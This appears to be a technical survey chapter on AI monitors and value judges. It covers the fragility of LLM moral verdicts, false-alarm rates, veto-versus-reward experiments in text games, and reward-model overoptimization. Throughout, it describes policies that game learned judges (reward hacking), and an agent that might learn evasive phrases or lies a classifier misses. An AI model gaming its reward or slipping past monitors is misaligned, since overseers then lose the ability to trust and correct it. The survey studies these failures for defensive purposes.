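A monitor reads an account of what happened, and accounts of the same events can differ greatly. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that ETHICS also used, without filtering for agreement. They had one model rewrite the dilemmas while preserving the moral conflict, and collected 129,156 verdicts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

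Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is hardly more than chance variation, since the models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of dilemmas when they were shown the same text again. Changing the point of view, for example from the forum's usual style to a third-person story, flipped 24.3%. The instructions mattered even more, with two structured versions producing the same verdict on only 67.6% of a sample of 1,200 texts. The instructions may matter less on ordinary posts, because this sample contained equal numbers of each main verdict, including "no one at fault", where verdicts were least stable.

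*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found more stability. One of its questions involves a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolor, both out in the rain. Across 262 paraphrased questions, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living subject first. The paraphrases had to keep the original's meaning and constraints, so this result doesn't contradict the large effect of point of view. A shop that switches its monitor from the refund agent's summaries to neutral logs should therefore measure the error rates again.

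A judge's verdicts can become more stable without becoming more accurate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a language model on moral arguments that it scored itself. Reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts on highly ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when the model was told the same conflict from each side, it still sided with both narrators about as often as before (44.0% compared with 45.3%). It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often.

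Some changes to a dilemma, such as higher stakes, ought to affect a judgment. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues that used 3,302 dilemmas, each escalating over five stages. As the stakes rose, the strength of the models' preferences shifted, but their ranking of values stayed largely the same.

### Telling that an answer is bad, and saying why

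If a monitor flags a message without giving a reason, the reviewer has to find the problem. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured the gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to explain them. They trained models of five sizes to summarize texts, predict whether a summary has flaws, and write critiques. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrects it to a video game.

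To compare the skills on one scale, they had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own prediction of which summary was less likely to be flawed. The second used the model's critiques, and people judged how serious each criticism was. If the first method picks better summaries, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't put into words. The first method did pick better summaries, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew. It also did better on logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

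Saunders and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the model recognizes a particular labeller's writing style and guesses that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. The gap therefore need not mean that the model has an insight it cannot express. Such guesses can be right on average, but a reviewer cannot check them, and a policy trained against them could improve its score by changing its style. People still found about 50% more flaws when they had the model's critiques.

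More recent evidence is less direct. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes contract-review systems scored separately on their verdict, the passage they cite and their rationale. A system can classify a clause correctly and still fail on the passage. Some of these failures come from the scoring, which compares the wording of the cited passage with that of a reference passage and rejects correct quotations that leave out boilerplate. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that they overwhelmingly justified their choices in the language of the highest stages of moral development. Some models' justifications didn't match the actions they chose. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence for a verdict, and a reviewer has to check it against the record.

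### When labellers disagree

People may label the same action differently because one of them was careless, because the description leaves out a fact, or because they hold different values. Collecting more labels helps with carelessness, and adding context to the description helps with missing facts, but neither resolves a difference in values.

Dataset builders often exclude examples on which annotators disagree, as ETHICS and its Japanese counterpart, *JETHICS* (2025), both do. Some disagreement remains even then. For example, annotators in India matched only 93.9% of the ETHICS commonsense labels. Agreement can be much lower without such filtering. The labellers who compared summaries for Saunders and colleagues agreed about 75% of the time.

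Suppose five people label each action and the majority decides. If 95% of the population would condemn an action, a random panel reaches the opposite verdict about 0.12% of the time. If 60% would condemn it, this happens 32% of the time. What a classifier learns from such labels, and how accurate it appears, therefore depend partly on who happened to be on the panel.

For the same reason, a threshold works better for clear harm than for contested cases. Say the shop blocks messages that score above 0.5 for dishonesty, and rewording a message can move its score by 0.1. A flat lie that scores 0.95 stays blocked however the agent words it. A message that doesn't mention a forgotten voucher might score 0.55, so whether the customer receives it depends on the wording. Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because it only changes which contested messages are near it.

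If the classifier could at least identify contested cases, the shop could send them to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 posts with split votes, measuring how often a model was less certain about a contested case than about a clear one. Guessing would score 50%, and the three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. Repeating the question may work better. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments, rewording tended to flip a model's verdict on the same dilemmas where its verdict varied when the question was repeated.

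### Rare harms and false alarms

Most actions that a deployed monitor checks are harmless, whereas test sets usually contain many harmful examples. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 actions are harmful, and that a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It catches 90 harmful actions but also flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so under 2% of its alarms are real.

This monitor is 99.5% accurate, but one that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate, so accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. The false-positive rate matters much more, as the following table shows for a fixed recall of 90%.

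| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

A seemingly high benchmark score can be far too low for monitoring. If Delphi's 7.2% error rate applied to harmless actions, Delphi would raise about 72,000 false alarms per million such actions.

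The monitor with a 0.5% false-positive rate is still informative, because an alarm multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by 180. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 170 hours to find the 90 harmful actions. If a second judge keeps 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, reviewers would have only 81 real and 250 false alarms to check, so about one in four would be real. This assumes that the second judge doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Automatically blocking every flagged action would avoid the review, but it would stop 5,000 harmless actions.

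### Ordinary cases and selected cases

All these error rates come from cases that people sampled or wrote without trying to fool the particular model being tested. They are a good guide to a monitor's performance on similar cases, but not on cases that a search selects because they score well.

Delphi's public release prompted an early search of this kind. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to the website soon got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and that the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children. These errors are compatible with its 92.8% accuracy on held-out examples, because visitors were looking for mistakes and shared the ones they found. An optimizer searches for a judge's errors in much the same way, as Wahi found with automated prompt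 rewriting.

A larger test set only partly solves the problem. A flaw might affect one ordinary message in a million, yet a search can make it far more common. A random test of 1,000 messages would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the flaw, and a test of a million would still miss it 37% of the time. To measure a judge's accuracy under optimization, researchers have to run the optimization and then check the results another way, as they did in text games with a classifier trained on ETHICS.

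## Experiments in text games: one moral classifier as a veto and as a reward

Hendrycks and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a veto with a reward in their 2021 Jiminy Cricket experiments. They used the same moral classifier in both roles, with the same game-playing agent, and measured how much harm the agent did in each case. Both the agent and the classifier are very weak by current standards.

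### How the two versions work

Jiminy Cricket consists of 25 text adventures from the 1980s. The player reads a description of a scene, types a command and earns points for solving puzzles. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral according to the study's labels.

To produce those labels, annotators spent six months reading the games' source code and marking each place where an action helps or harms someone. They graded each harm from 1 to 3, with lying as 1, theft as 2 and murder as 3. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the grades for the harm it does to others in one playthrough, averaged over all the games and five starting points in each.

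A small language model proposes commands, and a second network estimates the value Q of each one, which is the future reward the agent can expect after it. The agent then picks a command with probability proportional to e^Q. Training adjusts the estimates using the rewards that follow.

The classifier is a RoBERTa-large model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. It reads each command as a short sentence, such as "I steal the lamp.", and returns a score for how immoral it is. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold at 0.39, where the classifier flags 10% of the harmless commands. It isn't a good monitor, because given one immoral and one harmless command, it scores the immoral one higher only 72.5% of the time.

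In the veto version, the software scores all the proposed commands before the agent chooses, and subtracts 10 from the value of each flagged one. A flagged command becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely relative to unflagged commands. In the reward version, the agent chooses freely. If the classifier flags the chosen command, the software subtracts 0.5 from that turn's reward, and the agent learns from the result. Hendrycks and colleagues also ran both versions with the true labels in place of the classifier's, to see what a perfect moral model would achieve.

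| Version | Immorality score | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier as reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier as veto | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels as reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Perfect labels as veto | 0.13 | 3.52% |

With the classifier, the reward removed 31% of the immorality and the veto removed 39%. With perfect labels, the reward removed 60% and the veto removed 96%. The agent's points barely changed in any version. With the classifier, the veto did better than the reward in 18 of the 25 games, but three of those games accounted for more than half of the average difference. With perfect labels, the veto did better in 24 games.

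The paper's text gives the veto's reduction as 64%, but its table gives 39%. The larger figure probably comes from dividing the difference by the lower score instead of the higher one, since 3.13 is about 65% more than 1.90. The text also gives a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as 34%, when it is 26%, and the same error would roughly explain the 34%.

### Why perfect labels widen the gap

The reward did worse than the veto, and the gap grew from 0.25 to 1.13 when perfect labels replaced the classifier's. Perfect labels leave the agent no errors to exploit, so exploitation of the classifier's errors doesn't seem to explain why the reward did worse.

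A simpler explanation is that the penalty in the reward was too small. If a flagged command's estimated value falls by 0.5, the command becomes only about 1.6 times less likely, and a theft that earns five points is still worth committing. The veto subtracts 10, which is enough to rule out nearly all flagged commands that earn points. The two versions therefore differ in the size of the penalty as well as in how they apply it, and the results don't show how a reward with a penalty of 10 would have done.

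The gap is small with the classifier because both versions miss much of the same harm. The veto with perfect labels leaves an immorality score of only 0.13, from situations where the agent has no harmless option. So nearly all of the classifier veto's score of 1.90 must come from harm that the classifier failed to flag. Improving the labels also helps more than changing the classifier's role. Switching the classifier from reward to veto lowers the score by 0.25, but giving the reward version perfect labels lowers it by 0.89.

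The veto was also active from the start of training. With flagged commands almost unavailable, the agent could learn which of the remaining commands earn points, but it could also have learned to rely on harmful commands that the classifier misses. There is little sign that it did, since the agent with the veto did less harm than the plain agent at every stage of training. But it earned less than 4% of the available points, and an agent this weak can't search very hard for a classifier's mistakes. For the same reason, the experiments didn't seriously test the reward version for overoptimization.

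Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a reward has one basic advantage over a veto, because it can take account of what an action leads to. A veto has to be decided before the action, and "I pull the lever." sounds harmless whatever the lever does. Their classifier was apparently given the same short sentence in both versions, so the experiment did not use this advantage. Harm can also build up over many steps that each look acceptable, so Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanical Conscience* for judging whole sequences of actions.

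A reward can also teach an agent to plan. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) describes an early simulation in which a robot had to fetch milk from across a room with sixteen babies in it, five of them crying. The robot got extra reward for acting as people would. It comforted more babies than the simulated people it learned from, which Wu and Lin attribute to reinforcement learning passing a reward back to the earlier steps that led to it. A veto could have stopped the robot from running into the quiet babies, but it wouldn't have sent the robot towards the crying ones.

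### The same games with another moral model

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used the same games in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, but replaced the RoBERTa classifier with Delphi. They first checked the labels by showing crowdworkers 210 labelled scenes and the turns leading up to them. The workers agreed with the label on whether the conduct was good or bad only 67% of the time. One reason may be that the original annotators ignored context and, for example, always counted breaking into a house as wrong. Some of the "immorality" in the table above is therefore open to dispute, and the "perfect" labels are correct only by the study's own standard.

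Ammanabrolu and colleagues counted only whether an action was harmful, because the finer grades were even less reliable. By this measure, the original veto reduced harm by 37%, from 2.35 to 1.48, close to the 39% in the first study's table.

GALAD, the paper's own agent, uses the moral model before it starts playing. The language model that proposes commands is trained on transcripts of other games, with each command weighted by 1 − P(bad), where P(bad) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad. A command with a P(bad) of 90% thus has a tenth of the normal influence. This training makes the language model propose fewer harmful commands. GALAD had a harm score of 1.26 and earned 3.76% of the available points, doing less harm and playing slightly better than the agent with the original veto.

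Ammanabrolu and colleagues then added a smaller version of Delphi to GALAD, either as a veto or as a penalty in the reward. The veto left harm at 1.33 and points at 3.54%. The penalty did worse, with a harm score of 1.53 and 2.45% of the points. This is a second result in favor of the veto, and here the penalty mainly hurt the agent's play. The researchers suggest that an agent has trouble learning from two goals when the moral signal is noisy.

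GALAD's success complicates a simple rule against training on value models, because Delphi's scores do change the weights of the model that proposes commands. But that model trains on fixed transcripts and can't try new commands to see which ones get good scores from Delphi, so the training can't search for Delphi's errors. Training this way puts far less optimization pressure on the value model than using its scores as a reward, even though both methods change the agent permanently.

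### Adding the classifier after training

All of these agents learned with the moral model already in place. A developer who receives a finished agent might prefer to attach the classifier afterwards, which avoids retraining and keeps the classifier out of training. Researchers have often tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Pan and colleagues. It contains 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of options, with labels for deception, killing, stealing and other violations.

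Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents to earn points in ten of these games and added classifiers only when the agents played. For each scene, a classifier assigns every option a probability, which is higher the less likely the option is to involve a given violation. The software mixes this with the agent's own preferences:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a).

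At α = 0 the agent plays as it was trained to, and at α = 1 the classifier alone determines its actions. For comparison, Mujtaba and colleagues also trained agents with an artificial conscience from the original benchmark. Like the Jiminy Cricket veto, it lowers the estimated value of flagged options during training.

| Agent | Violations (random play = 100) | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
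| Random play | 100 | 12.0% |
| Trained for points only | 162 | 29.7% |
| Conscience during training | 106 | 27.7% |
| Classifier added afterwards, α = 0.2 | 106 | 19.2% |
| Classifier added afterwards, α = 0.5 | 100 | 15.6% |
| Classifier added afterwards, α = 1 | 95 | 11.9% |

At α = 0.5, the late classifier reduces violations from 162 to 100, but the agent loses nearly half its points. The conscience used during training reduces violations to 106 and lowers the agent's score by only two percentage points. The fairest comparison is probably with the late classifier at α = 0.2, where total violations are also 106 but the agent earns 19.2% of the points, compared with 27.7% when the conscience is used during training.

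One likely reason is that an agent trained only for points has learned plans that depend on violations. Suppose it has always reached the vault by stealing a key. If a classifier blocks the theft, the agent has little experience with alternatives. An agent that meets the same obstacle during training has thousands of attempts to find another way in. Some scenes require a violation to make progress, as Mujtaba and colleagues note, and any effective restriction will lower the score there.

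But some of the loss comes from the mixing formula, and a true veto would avoid that part. Suppose a scene has four harmless options, and the agent gives 95% probability to the one that advances the game. A classifier that rates them equally harmless gives each 25%. At α = 0.5, the agent then picks the useful option only 60% of the time, although nothing needed correcting. Mixing is also a poor way to prevent harm. If the agent gives 95% to killing a guard and the classifier gives it zero, the agent still kills the guard 47.5% of the time.

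The classifier partly replaces skilled play with random play, which commits fewer violations than the trained agent anyway. At α = 0.2, adding it to the agents that already had a conscience cut their share of the points from 27.7% to 18.3%, but reduced their violations only from 105.7 to 104.0. The classifiers' false alarms probably made this tradeoff worse. The one for killing recognizes 94% of killings, but its reported scores imply that only about one in nine of the options it flags involves killing.

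The totals are also somewhat unfair to the late classifiers, because Mujtaba and colleagues steered against a single kind of violation in each run, while the table averages the total violations over these runs. The conscience used in training covered harm more broadly. When they steered against deception at α = 0.5, deception fell from 142 to 79, compared with 98 for the conscience used in training. At the same α, steering against intending harm reduced it from 172 to 75, compared with 114 for the conscience used in training. Results vary enormously between the ten games, so small gaps between the methods' averages mean little.

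Late intervention can also sacrifice much less reward than this. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) used weaker models to restrain a stronger one in one MACHIAVELLI game. This reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the stronger model's reward, although a stricter target did lower it.

Developers can adjust a late classifier without retraining the agent, but this also makes its effect easy to undo. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifier's preferences and applied it at α = 0.8 to the agents with a conscience, deception rose from 98 to 162, a higher level than in the agents trained only for points.

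The MACHIAVELLI results are therefore evidence against adding the classifier only after training, at least for an agent that has learned to depend on harmful actions. They aren't evidence for using it as a reward, because the conscience that worked so well during training acted on the agent's choices and left the game's rewards unchanged. For the refund shop, the natural response would be to train the agent with the veto on, so that it learns honest ways to handle complaints. But a more capable agent could also learn which lies the veto misses.

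## Experiments that increase the pressure on a learned judge

The agents in the text games were too weak to search hard for a classifier's mistakes. To study the effects of a harder search, researchers increase the optimization pressure in steps and compare the value model's scores with a better measure of quality at each one. Collecting human judgments every time would cost too much, so these experiments mostly use a stronger model's judgments instead.

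### The curve that rises and then falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of work. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers by which was better, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of these labels. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

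The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gain in gold score, R, fits two simple curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gain is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. A distance of 2 means a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 drafts. Further search makes the answers worse, and at d = 4 the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

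The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Because reinforcement learning uses up KL divergence much faster than best-of-n, Gao and colleagues also plotted the gold score against the proxy score. On that plot the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Reinforcement learning is therefore no worse a way to use a proxy if it is stopped in time. But best-of-n is harder to push too far, because each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many drafts, whereas a training run continues past the peak unless someone stops it.

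Larger proxies had a smaller β. Halving β in the example moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles the peak gain to 2, although best-of-n would need about 24 million drafts to reach it. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it.

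A penalty for KL divergence did not change the gold score at any given distance from the original policy. It only made training settle at a shorter distance. Gao and colleagues call this "akin to early stopping" and warn that the result may depend on their training settings. The size of the policy also mattered little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

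The gold model is only a substitute for people, so the experiment can't capture any difference between the labels people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues think their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimization, have no separate reward model to exploit. They adjust the policy directly to favor the answers people preferred. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the independent judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, and Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Runs with a generous KL budget peaked after only a quarter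 of the training data. But one method showed little or no decline in the largest model, so the fall isn't inevitable at every scale and distance developers use.

### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more data, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move K nats from the original, the best possible gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K.

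The proof combines two limits. The first is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. If a share p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the developer can at best pick the top one out of roughly 2pM. When true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The second limit is that a policy that stays within K nats of one whose choices don't depend on quality can gain at most σ√(2K).

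The first limit grows very slowly with the amount of data. With p = 1, it is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%. The largest useful KL budget rises from about 7 nats to about 13. Searching further can't improve the best achievable result, because the data contain no more information about which answers are good.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 drafts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and one proportional to M explained only 57%. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

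The theory explains why the gains stop but not why quality would then decline. Its ideal proxy scores each answer at the average true value that the data imply, and maximizing that score doesn't lower quality on average. Quality can therefore decline only if a real proxy overrates some unfamiliar answers. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had written. They didn't train any policies, so their results don't show whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

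### Judges that score answers against a rubric

In newer experiments, a language-model judge often replaces the reward model. It checks each answer against a rubric for that prompt, much as the judge in MoReBench did, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This splits a vague overall score into questions that a person can inspect, which might make the reward harder for the policy to exploit.

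Three studies compare such a training judge with an independent one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. It counts a credit as wrong if the training judge newly accepts a criterion that three stronger models all reject. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) uses similar training questions but grades the policy on outside benchmarks every 20 steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao et al., 2026) plants a known bias in the training judge to detect when the policy finds it.

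| Experiment | Training judge | Independent judge | Where the two part | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside benchmark peaks at step 200 | Wrong credits rise from 39% to 65% of new credits |
| Same study, science | GPT-4o-mini | Same three models | Midway through training | Wrong credits rise from 63% to 75% |
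| Same study, both subjects | GPT-OSS-120B | Same three models | No clear parting | Wrong credits stay between 15% and 28% |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About step 240 | Grows from 29 to 44 points |
| Same study, science | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About step 200 | Averages 37 points late in training |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B with a bonus for one bias | Qwen3.5-27B without the bonus | Steps 68 to 478, depending on the bias | At most 0.5, the size of the bonus |

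A gap between the two judges' scores proves little, since one judge may simply be stricter. Yang and colleagues therefore look at how the scores change during training. A constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises, which is what happened here. In the medical run, the independent score peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the independent score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A stronger judge whose own errors change during training could still produce this pattern, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

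The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found fall into three types of roughly equal size. The judge gives credit when an answer meets only part of a criterion, when it merely implies what the criterion requires, or when it covers the right topic without making the specific claim required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have led the judge to make more of the same errors rather than new kinds. Wrong medical credits rose in the same way with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

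Some of a judge's biases are easier for a policy to find than others. Wang and colleagues gave a bonus for certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two kinds of task. In health answers, the policy began to exploit the bonus for blessings at step 68 and the one for self-praise only at step 460. In two of the eight runs, it didn't exploit the bias at all. It tended to find a bias sooner when the favored feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, because training on real quality then promoted the feature too. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that a judge's most dangerous biases may be those that favor features already common in good answers.

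The bias for self-praise affected more than the judge's scores. Training with it lowered the model's result on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a planted bias raised the result to 47.4.

### Predicting which errors training will find

A developer who tests a judge before training may find many flaws and want to know which ones matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply these two rates to get the exploit's "exposure", and predict that training will first find the exploit with the highest exposure.

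Suppose the refund agent writes 256 messages in each training step. One in a hundred contains an evasive phrase that the classifier passes 60% of the time, and one in a thousand contains a lie that the classifier always passes. The agent then receives about 1.5 undeserved rewards per step for the phrase but only about 0.26 for the lie. By this reasoning, the agent learns the phrase first, even though the classifier is worse at catching the lie.

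Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and judges that compare each answer with a reference solution. The exploits were 14 kinds of non-answer, such as an unsupported claim to be correct. The policy produced these unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier training data at different rates. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The exploit with the highest exposure came first in all 12, but the one the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

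They also recorded predictions before further runs. In six runs, they planted only two exploits, chosen so that exposure predicted one and one of its two factors predicted the other. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six. When they blocked one exploit by rule, these predictions were correct in three of four runs. The incorrect one involved an exploit that the judge accepted hardly more often than the policy's ordinary answers, so imitating it brought little advantage.

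Accuracy was a poor guide to a judge's safety as a target, and the better monitor of ordinary answers can be the worse target. The study included a judge and a version of it that its developers had trained further to check answers. The further-trained version was more accurate, at 97.9% compared with 93.3%, but it accepted two of the non-answers on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the further-trained version in all three runs and the original in only one.

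Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each one relative to the rest of its group. In a group of eight, an accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of the answers, but only 0.7 if it accepts 64%. An exploit therefore gets the largest advantage when honest attempts mostly fail. A shop that trained its agent mainly on cases where no honest reply satisfies the customer would create these conditions.

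However, exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, after the first had filled most of the policy's output, another replaced it because the judge accepted the new one even more often. Blocking the exploit that became dominant in a main run delayed the next one by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in another. The method also covers only exploits that someone has thought to measure, and it was tested on a small policy with planted habits. It is useful for deciding what to repair first, but low exposure for every known flaw wouldn't show that a judge is safe to train on.

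### What the defenses recover

The obvious defense is a stronger judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score on their outside medical benchmark reached 0.316 and did not peak before training ended. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. If Gao's curves apply here, the stronger judge has probably moved the peak beyond the end of the run.

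The three independent models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when they graded answers against the rubric, but they preferred the *untrained* policy on 78.4% when they compared answers without a rubric. The trained answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid. Overall quality fell less with the stronger judge than with the weaker one, by 0.95 rather than 2.26 points in medicine and 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science, on a seven-point scale. The stronger judge couldn't prevent the remaining loss by applying the same rubric more carefully.

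Developers can try to repair the rubric before training. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Rubric Armor*, one language model writes bad answers that satisfy every criterion, another confirms that they are bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch them. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, versus 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. These results are encouraging, but a better final score could mean either that answer quality still peaks and then declines, only later in training, or that it doesn't peak at all.

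Rubric dropout keeps the criteria unchanged but ignores a random subset of them at each training step. The judge scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. An answer that is good in many ways scores well whichever criteria remain, but one that relies on fooling the judge about a single criterion benefits only when that criterion is kept. The table below shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the independent judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

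| Share of criteria ignored | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late score | Science: peak | Science: late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

At best, dropout recovered 2 of the 3 points lost in medicine and 7 of the 17 lost in science. It barely changed the peak but slowed the decline that followed. The benefit persisted when training continued for two full passes through the data, but it varied with model size, and one of the smallest models gained nothing from the higher rate. Ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none. A rival method that gives more weight to whichever criteria best separate the policy's answers also did slightly worse, perhaps because the policy is learning to exploit those criteria.

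Dropout is less effective when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains in seven out of eight steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which further improved the independent score for every model size and in both subjects.

An ensemble spreads the risk over several reward models instead of several subsets of a rubric. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimization, and one of the papers they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. The normal noise model from the theory section shows why shared errors matter. With one reward model, best-of-16 raised true value by 1.25. Averaging five models with unrelated errors increases the gain to 1.61, but if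 all five share half of the error variance, the gain is only 1.40. With that much shared error, no number of models could raise it above 1.44. True value never falls in the noise model, so these figures don't show how an ensemble affects the peak. But if every member overrates the same unfamiliar answers, averaging won't stop true value from falling. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had a similar mix of errors, which gives some reason to expect this.

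Developers can also collect fresh labels during training and replace the proxy. From their fitted curve, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a distance d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. The gold score's peak would therefore lie k times as far out and be k times as high. Four rounds would quadruple the best achievable gain, but the score would still fall after the new peak. This assumes that each new proxy is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and they expect the rule to fail when the rounds become too short.

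Early stopping tries to end training at the peak, before the score falls. In the science run without dropout, stopping near step 200 would have kept a score of 67.5%, whereas the runs with dropout had fallen to about 53% by step 600. So stopping on time recovers roughly three times as many points as dropout does, and developers can combine the two. But the training judge's score was still rising at the peak, so it couldn't show when to stop. Yang and colleagues instead used a held-out judge that costs 20 times as much per token, which they could afford to run every 20 steps but not on every training answer.

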